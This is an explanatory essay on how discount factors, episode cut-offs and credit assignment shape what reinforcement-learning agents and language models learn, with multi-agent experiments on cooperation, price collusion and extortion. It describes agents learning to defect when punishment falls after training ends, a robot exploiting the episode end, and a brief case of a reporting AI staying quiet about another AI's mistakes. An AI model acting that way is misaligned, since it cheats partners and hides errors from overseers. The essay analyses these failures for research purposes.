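If the game stops after two rounds, the agent has four possible plans against grim trigger. Grim trigger cooperates in the first round and copies the agent's first move in the second.

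| Agent's two moves | Points | Return at γ = 1 | Return at γ = 0.3 | Return at γ = 0.3 if all points arrive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 40 + 40 | 80 | 52 | 24 |
| Cooperate, defect | 40 + 50 | 90 | 55 | 27 |
| Defect, cooperate | 50 + 12 | 62 | 53.6 | 18.6 |
| Defect, defect | 50 + 25 | 75 | 57.5 | 22.5 |

Without discounting, the best plan is to cooperate and then defect, which earns 90 points. Defecting in the first round lowers the agent's second-round score by 25 points, so training discourages it. Defecting in the second round would also be punished if the game continued, but punishment after the episode ends does not affect the update. Raising γ cannot discourage this second defection, because γ is already 1.

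A longer episode delays defection. Over 100 rounds, the best plan is to cooperate in the first 99 and defect in the last. If the partner needs ten rounds to notice cheating, the best plan is to cheat in the last ten rounds, or throughout if the episode has ten rounds or fewer. Training therefore gives the agent a reason to be honest only if the episode lasts longer than cheating can stay hidden.

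These plans assume that the agent can tell when the end is near. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) compares agents that can see the remaining time with agents that can't. In its simplest example, an agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump into a trap. Jumping earns 1 point, but the agent loses 1 point on every later step in the trap. An agent that can see the remaining time learns to jump only on the last step, so that the episode ends before the penalties begin. An agent that can't see it does best to stay out of the trap.

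The same thing happened with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. Pardo and colleagues trained it in episodes of 300 steps using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. When its inputs included the remaining time, the robot learned to hurl itself forward just before the end, which they call a "photo finish". It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued, but the episode ended before the fall could reduce its reward.

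Hiding the clock can therefore prevent some defection at the end. If the agent in the two-round game can't tell the rounds apart and has to make the same move in both, it earns 80 by cooperating and 75 by defecting. But hiding the clock also makes learning harder. The same situation leads to a large total reward early in an episode and a small one late, and an agent without a clock can't tell why. Pardo and colleagues found that, at γ = 1, PPO often failed badly on their robot tasks when it wasn't given the remaining time. Hiding the clock from a language model would be difficult anyway, since it can count the turns in its own transcript.

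### Estimates that reach past the cut-off

Training can account for rewards that would come after the last recorded step. Many algorithms, including PPO, train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the value of a situation, which is the return the agent can expect from there on. When a time limit interrupts an episode, the algorithm can add the critic's estimate for the final situation in place of the rewards that would have followed. This is called bootstrapping.

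In the second round of the two-round game, with γ = 0.5, an algorithm that treats the cut-off as a true end compares 50 for defecting with 40 for cooperating. An algorithm that bootstraps instead adds half the value of what comes next, which is 80 if the partner is still cooperating and 25/(1−0.5) = 50 if the partner has begun to punish. Cooperating then scores higher, at 40 + 40 = 80 against 50 + 25 = 75 for defecting, because the algorithm counts punishment that would fall after the cut-off.

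Pardo and colleagues used bootstrapping at the time limit to train Hopper in episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

However, the critic needs data to make these estimates. In two-round episodes, an agent that defects in the first round is punished in the second, and over many such episodes the critic can learn that facing a punishing partner is worth 50. In one-round episodes, the agent never faces a punishing partner, so the critic has no data on how bad that is. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from varied situations for this reason. For example, a purchasing agent could start some of its training weeks with a supplier it has already cheated. But it would learn nothing about punishment if the simulated supplier kept shipping as before.

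Gymnasium, a widely used library of training environments, distinguishes a task that has really ended from one that a time limit has cut short. Its documentation page *Handling Time Limits* explains that an algorithm should bootstrap only in the second case. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) compared PPO on whole episodes with PPO on 128-step pieces joined by bootstrapping. Bootstrapping was essential for HalfCheetah, a running robot, but seemed to hurt on CartPole, a pole-balancing task. The choice between γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 mattered less overall, though 0.99 gave better results on HalfCheetah.

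### When the reward arrives

The last column of the table shows the results when the agent receives all its points at the end. At γ = 0.3, an agent that receives points as it earns them does best by defecting twice. If it receives them all together after the second round, the discount shrinks them by the same factor, and cooperating first becomes the better choice. Discounting reduces a reward's value according to the delay between the action and the reward, so giving the points later can remove the advantage of quick gains.

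Delaying the reward can capture consequences that an early reward would miss. If a grader scores a purchasing agent on Friday by the money left in the account, a dishonest invoice dispute raises the score. If the grader waits until the supplier has responded, the score can include the worse terms that follow. But the developer has to run the simulation for longer and gets fewer scores from the same amount of computing. Alternatively, an overseer can reward a step immediately based on the consequences they foresee, as in a method called MONA.

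### Why designers choose shorter horizons than the task implies

Designers often choose a lower γ for statistical reasons, including noise, even when a factory expects to trade for years and would seem to need a value very close to 1. If every reward carries independent noise of the same size, the variance of the return is proportional to 1/(1−γ²). This is about 50 at γ = 0.99 and about 5 at γ = 0.9, so the algorithm needs far fewer episodes at γ = 0.9 to tell a good action from a lucky one.

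Errors in an agent's model of its environment are another reason to plan over a shorter horizon. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied an agent that estimates from limited data how its environment responds to its actions, then plans with that model. They distinguished the discount factor used to evaluate results from the one used for planning. They found that planning with a lower discount factor can give better results, as measured by the higher one, even with unlimited computing power.

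Their explanation is that γ controls how many policies the planner is choosing between. If the rewards are fixed but the environment's responses can vary, only one policy can be best at γ = 0, the one that takes the largest immediate reward (assuming no ties). As γ rises, more policies can be best, each under some pattern of responses. With 10 situations and 2 actions there are 1,024 possible policies, and for γ close enough to 1 at least 256 of them can be best. A planner with that many options and little data is likely to pick a policy that exploits accidents in the data, which statisticians call overfitting.

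Jiang and colleagues put an upper limit on the resulting loss, and it has two parts. The first, which is the cost of short-sightedness, is proportional to

(γ_true − γ) / ((1−γ_true)(1−γ)),

and vanishes when the planner uses the true discount factor. The second is the cost of the model's errors. It grows at least as fast as 1/(1−γ)² and shrinks as the data accumulate. The best γ is usually somewhere in between. In 1,000 randomly generated problems with a true discount factor of 0.99, the best planning factor rose with the amount of data but stayed well below 0.99 on average, even with the largest datasets they tried.

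Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a related result for algorithms that learn values without a model. Training with a lower γ produces exactly the same sequence of estimates as training with the true one, γ_true, and adding a penalty of

(γ_true − γ)/(2γ) × (estimated value)²,

once the rewards and the size of each learning step are rescaled to match. For a true factor of 0.99, the multiplier is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.49 at γ = 0.5. Statisticians call such a penalty regularisation, because it stops a model from making extreme estimates on thin evidence. In simulated robot tasks limited to 200,000 steps of experience, Amit and colleagues found the best γ to be around 0.99, and lower values generally did better with less experience. The benefit was smaller when the data covered some situations much more than others.

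Later work extends the pattern to other settings. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that an agent learning only from a fixed set of recordings also needs a lower γ when the set is small or leaves out many situations. *HaM-World* (2026) varied how many steps a planner looks ahead with a learned model. The best number was between 6 and 14 on all four tasks. Because prediction errors compound, performance on three of the tasks was 9 to 86 per cent lower at 20 steps than at the planner's normal setting of 6.

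A discount factor γ chosen to reduce noise also reduces the weight the agent gives to future retaliation. If cheating stays hidden for ten rounds, grim trigger deters it only when γ is at least 0.91. A designer who uses 0.8 because data are scarce will train the agent to cheat, even if the factory's owner cares about the next ten years. The penalty in Amit and colleagues' result falls most heavily on large value estimates, such as the value of a long, profitable relationship.

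Designers can avoid guessing γ. Jiang and colleagues tried cross-validation, which builds a model from part of the data and tests candidate values of γ on the rest, and it came close to the best fixed value at every dataset size. Amit and colleagues point to schedules that raise γ as learning proceeds and to a 2018 method that adjusts γ automatically during training. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent plans further ahead where its model has been more accurate. Each method selects whatever horizon improves a measured score. If the score leaves out the supplier's reaction, automatic tuning does not favor a horizon long enough to include it.

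### Language models: no discount, but an early end

Developers of language models mostly don't discount rewards. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of training methods, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all frameworks set γ = 1. In the standard set-up, each token is a step, each complete response is an episode, and the model receives a single reward at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With γ = 1, that reward counts the same for the first token as for the last.

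Discounting by token would favour short answers. At γ = 0.99, the first token of a 1,000-token response would receive about 1/23,000 of the final reward. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) says developers usually don't discount because they don't want to penalise long responses relative to short ones. Many do add separate limits on length. Yang and colleagues describe one method that gives no reward to a response over a set number of tokens, and another that increases the penalty the further a response goes over the limit.

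One exception is *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025), which used γ = 0.98, an effective horizon of only 50 tokens. Its model correctly answered 88.1 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 87.1 per cent at γ = 1. The model could presumably solve most of these problems before this training, so the result is weak evidence about tasks in which success depends on learning to make a new choice early on.

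Even a discount factor of 1 gives no weight to anything after the episode ends. If the episode is one response, the user's reaction in the next message has no effect on training. Bootstrapping could extend the signal past the end of the episode, but Yang and colleagues found that researchers have barely explored it for language models and that most methods use the complete result instead. A developer who wants a language model to learn from retaliation therefore needs episodes long enough to include the retaliation and a grader that counts it.

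### How one reward reaches thousands of tokens

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one of the two most common algorithms, assigns the final reward without a critic. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then usually divides by the standard deviation. With that division, if one attempt in four succeeds, it scores about +1.73 and each failure scores about −0.58. This single score for the whole response replaces a separate score for each step (*Towards Better Training Signal*, 2026). Every token in the successful attempt therefore becomes more likely, including those in any mistakes the model recovered from. If all four attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

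PPO uses its critic to give each token its own score. The critic estimates the chance of success before and after every token, and a rise in the estimate adds to that token's score. PPO adds up these changes from the token onwards, giving a change l tokens later a weight of (γλ)ˡ, where λ (lambda) is a second setting between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, a change 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.6 per cent.

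Lowering the discount factor γ makes later rewards worth less, whereas lowering λ makes the algorithm rely more on the critic, whose estimates already include later rewards if they are accurate. A PPO-trained purchasing agent with a low λ can still learn to pay its supplier, but only if the critic has learned to predict lower later rewards when the supplier goes unpaid.

Some agents that act in an environment are trained with a discount factor γ below 1, applied per action instead of per token. *GROW* (2026), which trains agents that see and act in an open world, uses γ to give earlier actions less credit for later success. Its tests of different γ values show a trade-off between crediting the right nearby actions and completing long tasks.

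### Why early choices get little credit in long tasks

A long episode with γ = 1 includes late consequences in the sum, but the model may still learn little from them. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions caused a result. An agent's episode now commonly lasts from 10 to more than 100 turns, and in one software-engineering set-up the average was about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. GRPO gives one wrong tool call at turn 3 the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than in a single-turn task.

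Measuring how an early choice affects the final outcome can take a lot of data. Suppose, hypothetically, that paying an invoice early in a long job raises the chance of final success from 50 to 55 per cent, and the rest is luck. To detect the difference reliably (at two standard errors), a developer would need about 800 attempts in which the agent paid and 800 in which it did not. GRPO's credit for the early choice is right on average, but noise can obscure it for a long time, while the immediate saving from refusing to pay may be visible in every attempt.

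Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, trace part of the noise to GRPO's baseline. GRPO compares every action with the average result from the start of the task. Once an agent has made a successful search, its chance of finishing well may be much higher than at the start, so even a poor next action can look good. In their multi-turn search experiment, this mismatch grew with the number of turns. They also found that GRPO became unstable on longer tasks, while PPO remained stable but learned more slowly because it first had to train its critic. Their remedy compares the agent's actions with those in successful attempts and groups actions with similar meanings, so two wordings of the same search query count as evidence about each other.

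In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters and measured the decline on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as finding an object and heating it. Short tasks need at most four actions if done perfectly, and long ones need more than seven.

| Training method | Success on short tasks | Medium | Long |
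|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 58.2% | 54.0% | 47.4% |
| GRPO | 76.7% | 73.9% | 53.5% |
| GiGPO | 90.7% | 84.3% | 79.5% |
| BEACON | 96.8% | 87.0% | 92.9% |

GRPO's success rate fell from 76.7 to 53.5 per cent, partly because long tasks are harder. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not trained on these tasks, also fell, from 84.8 to 58.7 per cent. But Wang and colleagues also found direct signs of poor credit assignment. In between 39 and 47 per cent of GRPO's attempts, the model completed some part of the task and then failed. These attempts scored zero, the same as attempts that achieved nothing. When the model took the same action in the same situation in different attempts, GRPO at its worst gave contradictory credit to more than 40 per cent of these actions.

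### What the fixes do to the horizon

GiGPO, an earlier method, compares actions that different attempts took from the same situation. BEACON, Wang and colleagues' method, divides each attempt into stretches at milestones, such as picking up the right object. Actions that lead to a milestone earn a reward even if the attempt later fails, and actions closer to the milestone earn more. It then compares each stretch only with the same stretch in other attempts that reached the same milestone, and adds GRPO's score for the whole task. The share of attempts the model learned from rose from 23.7 to 82.0 per cent, and the success rate on long tasks reached 92.9 per cent.

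How rewards fade before a milestone made a large difference to success. BEACON multiplies the reward by a factor for each step between an action and the milestone. With a factor of 0.95, average success over all tasks was 91.4 per cent. Success was 81.2 per cent when only the action that completed the milestone earned the reward, and 71.8 per cent when every action in the stretch leading to the milestone earned the same amount, slightly below GRPO's 72.8 per cent.

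Milestones have a drawback for cooperation. BEACON assumes that how an agent reaches a milestone hardly affects what follows. That is reasonable when the task is picking up a mug, but false when a supplier remembers being cheated. If the purchasing agent's first milestone is to close the week's accounts under budget, disputing a correct invoice helps it get there. The supplier responds in a later stretch, and BEACON deliberately keeps later stretches out of the credit for earlier ones, so only the score for the whole task can count against the dispute.

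When Wang and colleagues removed that score and left only the milestone comparisons, average success on ALFWorld fell from 91.4 to 23.4 per cent, because the model learned actions that reached milestones and then led to failure. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site where milestones track the final goal more closely, success fell only from 75.6 to 67.9 per cent.

The preference for step-by-step rewards is widespread. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks and found that researchers add such rewards in both training and evaluation as final results become less informative. They warn that training and evaluation may then rely on the same mistaken idea of progress. A developer who trained and tested the purchasing agent on weekly budgets would see excellent results while the factory lost its suppliers.

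Another approach improves credit assignment without cutting off later consequences. The developer saves the complete state of a simulation just before a decision, plays out the rest of the task once with each choice, and repeats this many times. Zhang shows that the average difference in results is an unbiased estimate of the choice's effect under those conditions, whereas a written record of past attempts may not be enough to tell even whether the choice helped or hurt. For the disputed invoice, the developer would simulate the following months with the bill paid and with it unpaid. Each comparison requires completing the task at least twice, and the supplier has to be part of a simulation the developer can reset.

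## Getting learning agents to find cooperation

The purchasing agent in the earlier examples trained against a partner that already played grim trigger. If the supplier is also a learning system, it begins with no settled strategy, so at first nothing deters the agent from cheating it. Even with a discount factor above the critical value, two learners often end up defecting against each other permanently.

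### Q-learning

Many experiments on this question use Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. The agent keeps a table with one number, called a Q-value, for each action in each situation. The Q-value estimates the total discounted reward the agent will get if it takes that action now and the actions with the highest Q-values afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that remembers only the last round can face four situations (both players cooperated, both defected, only the agent defected, or only its opponent defected). It has two actions in each, so its table has eight entries.

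After every round, the agent updates the entry for the action it has just taken:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation).

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Future rewards affect the update only through the last term, which γ multiplies.

Suppose α = 0.15 and γ = 0.9, both players cooperated in the last round, and the agent's entry for defecting in that situation is 370. The agent defects while its partner cooperates, and earns 50. In the resulting situation, the higher of its two entries is 280, because the partner has usually punished it there. The bracketed term is 50 + 0.9 × 280 = 302, so the new entry is 0.85 × 370 + 0.15 × 302 ≈ 360. The agent now values defecting slightly less than before, even though defecting earned it the highest payoff in the game.

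The agent usually takes the action with the higher Q-value but sometimes acts at random. It needs this exploration because it has to defect to discover that a partner punishes defection, and it has to cooperate to discover that a partner repays cooperation.

### Twelve versions of the prisoner's dilemma

Kasberger and colleagues combined each of their three rewards for mutual cooperation (32, 40 and 48 points) with discount factors of 0.50, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95. In each of the twelve treatments, they trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learning agents with a learning rate (α) of 0.15 and a memory of one round. Exploration faded over time, and random moves visited each table entry about 20 times on average. Training stopped once neither agent had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds. The researchers then recorded how often the agents cooperated over another 1,000 rounds.

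They compared these rates with those of people in laboratory games, where the discount factor was the chance of another round. Eight of the human treatments came from earlier studies, and 240 new participants played the other four. The "confidence needed" in the table below is again how sure a player must be that the other player is using grim trigger, rather than always defecting, for cooperation to be the better choice.

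| Points for mutual cooperation | Critical δ | δ | Confidence needed | Algorithms cooperate | People cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.50 | never pays | 0% | 8% |
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 81% | 0% | 19% |
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 22% | 9% | 36% |
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 10% | 38% | 52% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 72% | 0% | 21% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 27% | 0.4% | 60% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 9% | 39% | 80% |
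| 40 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 5% | 55% | 83% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 38% | 3% | 45% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 16% | 31% | 68% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 6% | 66% | 89% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 3% | 60% | 88% |

Eleven of the twelve treatments have a discount factor above the critical value, yet in four of those eleven the algorithms cooperated in at most 3 per cent of rounds. With 40 points and δ = 0.75, the discount factor is nearly twice the critical value, but the algorithms almost never cooperated, while people cooperated in 60 per cent of rounds. With 48 points and δ = 0.5, the discount factor is six times the critical value, and the algorithms cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds.

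The confidence needed predicts the results much better. The algorithms cooperated in less than 10 per cent of rounds in treatments where the confidence needed was above 20 per cent, and in at least 31 per cent of rounds where it was below 17 per cent. A Q-learning agent holds no beliefs about its partner's strategy, but the payoffs that set the confidence needed also determine how much the agent loses by cooperating with a defector and how much it gains once cooperation is established. A developer who wants two learners to cooperate therefore needs a discount factor far above the critical value, and even a discount factor of 0.95 did not produce full cooperation in any of these treatments.

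People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve treatments, and significantly more in eight. The gap of 41 percentage points at δ = 0.9 with 40 points was not significant, probably because there were only six groups of people and the algorithms' results varied so much. The standard deviation across pairs was 45 percentage points, close to the largest possible for an average of 39, so most pairs must have ended near full cooperation or near none. A developer who trained only one pair at this setting could easily draw the wrong conclusion about it.

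People also have an advantage in this comparison because they have spent their lives dealing with others and can guess what a partner intends, whereas the algorithms start with no experience.

### Exploration, memory and changing partners

More exploration increased cooperation where it was already attractive and reduced it elsewhere. When Kasberger and colleagues raised the average number of random visits to each entry from 20 to 1,000, cooperation at δ = 0.95 rose from 55 to 85 per cent with 40 points and from 60 to 91 per cent with 48, slightly above the human rates. But cooperation fell from 39 to about 20 per cent with 40 points and δ = 0.9, and from 38 to 8 per cent with 32 points and δ = 0.95.

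The payoffs may explain part of the fall at 32 points. Random moves keep interrupting cooperation, so a lasting strategy has to recover from them. The agents that explored most usually recovered by playing win-stay, lose-shift, which punishes a defection for only one round. With 32 points for cooperation, a defector gains 18 at once and loses only 7 in the next round, so the strategy cannot deter defection at any discount factor. Kasberger and colleagues describe it as an equilibrium in this treatment, but it cannot be one with these payoffs.

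Longer memory had no consistent effect. With the normal amount of exploration, agents that remembered three rounds usually cooperated less than those that remembered one, perhaps because their larger tables take longer to fill with good estimates. With 1,000 random visits per entry, 40 points and δ = 0.95, remembering two rounds raised cooperation to 97 per cent.

In all these runs, each agent trained with a single partner. Kasberger and colleagues also tried groups of ten, in which agents changed partners after each game, as people did in the laboratory. Cooperation then stayed below 10 per cent unless δ was 0.95 and the reward for mutual cooperation was at least 40 points. Among fixed pairs, for example, cooperation was 66 per cent with δ = 0.9 and a reward of 48 points. A purchasing agent that learns to cooperate when it trains with one simulated supplier may therefore not do so when it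 trains with many.

### What the algorithms learned to do

Because the tables are so small, Kasberger and colleagues could read each agent's strategy directly from its Q-values. When mutual cooperation gave each agent 48 points and the discount factor was 0.9 or more, most agents trained in fixed pairs learned a strategy the researchers call "win-shift, lose-shift", which cooperates only if both players defected in the last round. Two such agents alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they average 36.5 points each per round instead of 48.

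This explains why cooperation with 48 points falls from 66 to 60 per cent in the table as δ rises from 0.9 to 0.95. More patience made these agents more likely to play win-shift, lose-shift, which cooperates half the time. The share playing it rose from 56 to 64 per cent over the same range.

The strategy is also easy to exploit. A partner who always defects against it earns 50 and 25 in alternate rounds, more than the 48 and 25 from playing along. Kasberger and colleagues suggest that the strategy arises by accident. While both agents are defecting, an agent's estimate for defecting may drift below its estimate for cooperating. If this happens to both agents at about the same time, they both cooperate, earn 48 each and become more likely to cooperate after the next mutual defection. The pattern did not depend much on the starting values in the table.

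People used different strategies to cooperate. In the four treatments with at least 40 points and δ of at least 0.9, between 83 and 95 per cent of them played grim trigger, tit-for-tat (which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move) or a close variant. Algorithms almost never learned grim trigger in fixed pairs, but it became their main cooperative strategy in the groups of ten, where win-shift, lose-shift disappeared. This may be because an agent that has been punishing one partner gets a fresh start when it begins a new game with another.

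A cooperation rate therefore says little about why agents cooperate or whether they would go on doing so with a different partner.

### Collusion

Economists first became interested in these algorithms because shops and airlines use software to set prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two Q-learning agents sell competing products, each choosing one of 15 prices in every period. Each agent saw both prices from the previous period and tried to maximise only its own profit. The agents were not told to collude and could communicate only through their prices.

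With a discount factor of 0.95, the agents gained about 85 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make over ordinary competition. With three sellers the figure was 64 per cent, and with four it was 56.

High prices alone do not show that the sellers were deterring each other from cutting them. In an earlier study by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, algorithms with no foresight and no memory restricted their output more than far-sighted ones did, which suggests that they had failed to learn the best strategy. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one trained agent to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its own price in the next period, typically by 13 per cent from one common starting price, and both then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. The cut lowered the first agent's discounted profit in more than 95 per cent of cases, by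 3 to 4 per cent on average.

When a seller cuts its price, it defects against the other seller, and customers benefit. Patience helps two sellers keep prices high for the same reason that it helps a purchasing agent pay its supplier. Calvano and colleagues point out that competition law typically targets explicit agreements, which their pricing agents never made. Training that makes AI systems good at sustaining cooperation would presumably also make them good at sustaining arrangements that harm somebody else. For example, an AI that makes mistakes and another meant to report them might both score better if the second kept quiet.

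Collusion generally rose with the discount factor, except at the extremes. As the discount factor fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the share of the cartel profit dropped smoothly from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent, and up to 12 of those 16 points could come from rounding in the list of prices. The share rose slightly as the discount factor fell below 0.35, and it fell as the discount factor came very close to 1.

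Calvano and colleagues attribute these reversals to the discount factor's effect on learning. Suppose an agent earns a steady reward of r per period. Its Q-value settles at r/(1−γ), and each reward contributes α × r to the update, a fraction α(1−γ) of that value. At α = 0.15, that fraction is 15 per cent for γ = 0, 0.75 per cent for γ = 0.95 and 0.015 per cent for γ = 0.999. A very patient agent therefore learns extremely slowly from each reward, while a very impatient one may overreact to its rival's random moves. Changing γ alone changes both how much the agent values future rewards and how fast it learns about them.

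### Why independent learners slide into defection

An independent learner treats its partner as part of the environment. Watkins's algorithm is guaranteed to find the best strategy eventually if the environment's rules stay fixed and the agent explores enough. When the partner is also learning, those rules change with the partner's strategy, so the guarantee no longer applies and a strategy that worked earlier may stop working.

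Early training is particularly bad for cooperation. Suppose the partner still moves at random, and mutual cooperation earns 40 points. Cooperating earns 40 or 12 points with equal probability, an average of 26. Defecting earns 50 or 25, an average of 37.5. The partner's next move doesn't depend on what the agent does now, so defecting is better by 11.5 points at every discount factor.

The partner has to become quite responsive before this changes. Suppose it cooperates with probability 0.5 + d after the agent cooperates and 0.5 − d after the agent defects. In the long run, an agent that always cooperates averages 26 + 28d and one that always defects averages 37.5 − 25d. Even a perfectly patient agent therefore does better by always cooperating only if d is above about 0.22, which means the partner cooperates at least 72 per cent of the time after the agent cooperates and at most 28 per cent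 of the time after it defects. But the partner faces the same incentives and is also learning to defect whatever happens. Once both do so, an agent that tries cooperating alone loses 13 points in that round and gains nothing in later ones.

Barnett and Burden (2022), in *Oases of Cooperation*, found that learners using neural networks also mostly learned to defect. They trained agents with PPO and with deep Q-networks (DQN), which replace the table of Q-values with a neural network. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 5 and the other player got 0, so the critical discount factor was 0.5. Two agents trained together in games of 100 rounds, with different values of γ and the learning rate across runs. The DQN agents learned to defect at almost every setting, and the PPO agents defected most of the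 time.

Random game lengths did not help, but this is weak evidence against the idea that an uncertain ending supports cooperation. No game could last longer than 100 rounds, and the agents could count the rounds because they saw the full history. An agent that reached round 100 would know it was the last, and backward induction from there still favours defection in every round.

When Barnett and Burden showed the agents only the last round or the last five, a few settings produced cooperation, the "oases" of the title. PPO agents with a one-round memory cooperated at γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of one in a million. At the same γ and ten times that learning rate, one agent learned tit-for-tat and the other learned to defect, so both ended up mostly defecting. A developer could therefore lose cooperation by making a change that looks like routine tuning. However, these runs lasted only 100,000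 rounds for DQN and 400,000 for PPO, while Kasberger and colleagues' agents trained for at least 100 million.

Barnett and Burden also trained their agents against a fixed partner before pairing them with each other. DQN agents that had learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat switched to constant defection soon after being paired. PPO agents did better if their first partner played tit-for-tat and then, from a random round onwards, always defected. An agent can do well against this partner only by cooperating while it cooperates and defecting once it stops. Pairs trained this way went on to cooperate about 90 per cent of the time. But they quickly stopped answering defection with defection, as tit-for-tat would, so any other partner could exploit them.

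### Patience in richer games

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergence of cooperation* that more patient agents cooperated more, as the theory predicts. They placed 10,000 Q-learning agents on a grid, where each plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. An agent's reputation, between 0 and 1, rises when it cooperates and falls when it defects. Cooperation increased with the discount factor γ and decreased with the learning rate α, and appeared only when γ was large and α small. Zhao and colleagues explain that a fast learner overwrites its past experience and settles too early on whatever gives an immediate reward.

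Part of the effect comes from the reward, however, which mixes the agent's own payoff with its neighbours' average payoff and gives theirs more weight the better their reputation is. With the payoffs used to test the discount factor, defecting raises an agent's own average payoff by 0.42 and lowers its neighbours' by 0.355. If the neighbours' average reputation is above 0.54, defecting reduces the agent's reward immediately, so even an agent with γ = 0 would have reason to cooperate. The experiment shows that patience helps a population reach that level of reputation, which is a weaker result than cooperation among purely selfish agents.

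Slower learning is not always better. In Kasberger and colleagues' treatments with at least 40 points and δ of at least 0.9, about 70 per cent of agents always defected at a learning rate of α = 0.05, compared with about 20 per cent at higher rates.

In an influential experiment, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues found that more patient agents cooperated less (*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, 2017). Their games have no single action for cooperating or defecting, so agents have to learn how to do either through a long series of movements. In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove the rival for a while. The attacker earns nothing directly for this, but it has all the apples to itself until the rival returns. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey and earn more if both are close by when one catches it. The more patient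 agents, those with higher discount factors, fired more often in Gathering and hunted alone more often in Wolfpack.

Leibo and colleagues suggest that firing the beam in Gathering is an investment, because the agent spends time aiming now and collects extra apples later. An agent that discounts future rewards steeply therefore does not fire. When apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, even the patient agents left each other alone. Leibo and colleagues offer no similar explanation for Wolfpack.

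The agents' design also removed much of what makes patience useful in a repeated game. Each agent chose its action only from what it could currently see, so it could not retaliate for an attack that had left no visible trace. Without retaliation, a longer horizon makes an agent give more weight to the delayed gains from defection but to few delayed costs, as in the models of takeover where nobody can punish the AI afterwards. A developer who increases γ in a complex environment therefore needs to check that the other agents can remember defection and respond to it.

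### Extending the horizon to the partner's learning

A partner can respond to defection by retaliating within the game, and a partner that learns can also change its strategy between games. Ordinary training leaves out the second response. If the episode is one game, the partner's next update happens after the episode ends, so no discount factor can make the agent take it into account.

In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a method called LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which adds the partner's next update to the calculation. Write φ₁ and φ₂ for the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and J₁ and J₂ for their expected returns. An independent learner changes φ₁ in the direction that increases J₁(φ₁, φ₂). A LOLA agent instead increases

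J₁(φ₁, φ₂ + Δφ₂), where Δφ₂ = η × ∂J₂/∂φ₂.

Δφ₂ is the step the partner would take to improve its own return, and η is the step size. The step depends on φ₁ because the agent's behavior affects which actions raise the partner's return. If the agent reciprocates cooperation, the partner gets a higher return by cooperating, so its next step is to cooperate more. The formula includes the effect of that step on the agent's own return. Two LOLA agents can learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where independent learners fail to.

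Each LOLA agent assumes its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false if the partner uses LOLA too. The agent also needs a model of the partner's policy and learning rule, and it has to calculate how one gradient changes another, which is hard to estimate from noisy experience.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, avoid these calculations by making the agent's episode longer. Suppose a partner updates its policy after every 100-round game. If the agent's episode covers ten of these games, its return includes the effects of nine of the partner's updates. The agent can remember all the games so far, so it can observe how its partner learns. It updates its own policy only after the tenth game.

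Their method, COALA-PG, also accounts for how learners usually pool their experience. A partner plays a batch of games in parallel and updates on their average, so the agent's actions in one game change how the partner plays in every game of the next batch. COALA-PG therefore credits each action with the later return averaged over the whole batch. When the researchers removed this feature, or used an older method called M-FOS, the agents went back to defecting.

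The agents used their longer horizon to extort ordinary learners. They rewarded the partner just enough to teach it to cooperate, then defected increasingly often towards the end of the episode. An extortionate player leaves its partner slightly better off than mutual defection would and keeps most of the gains, much like the earlier example in which one player averages 45 points and the other 26.

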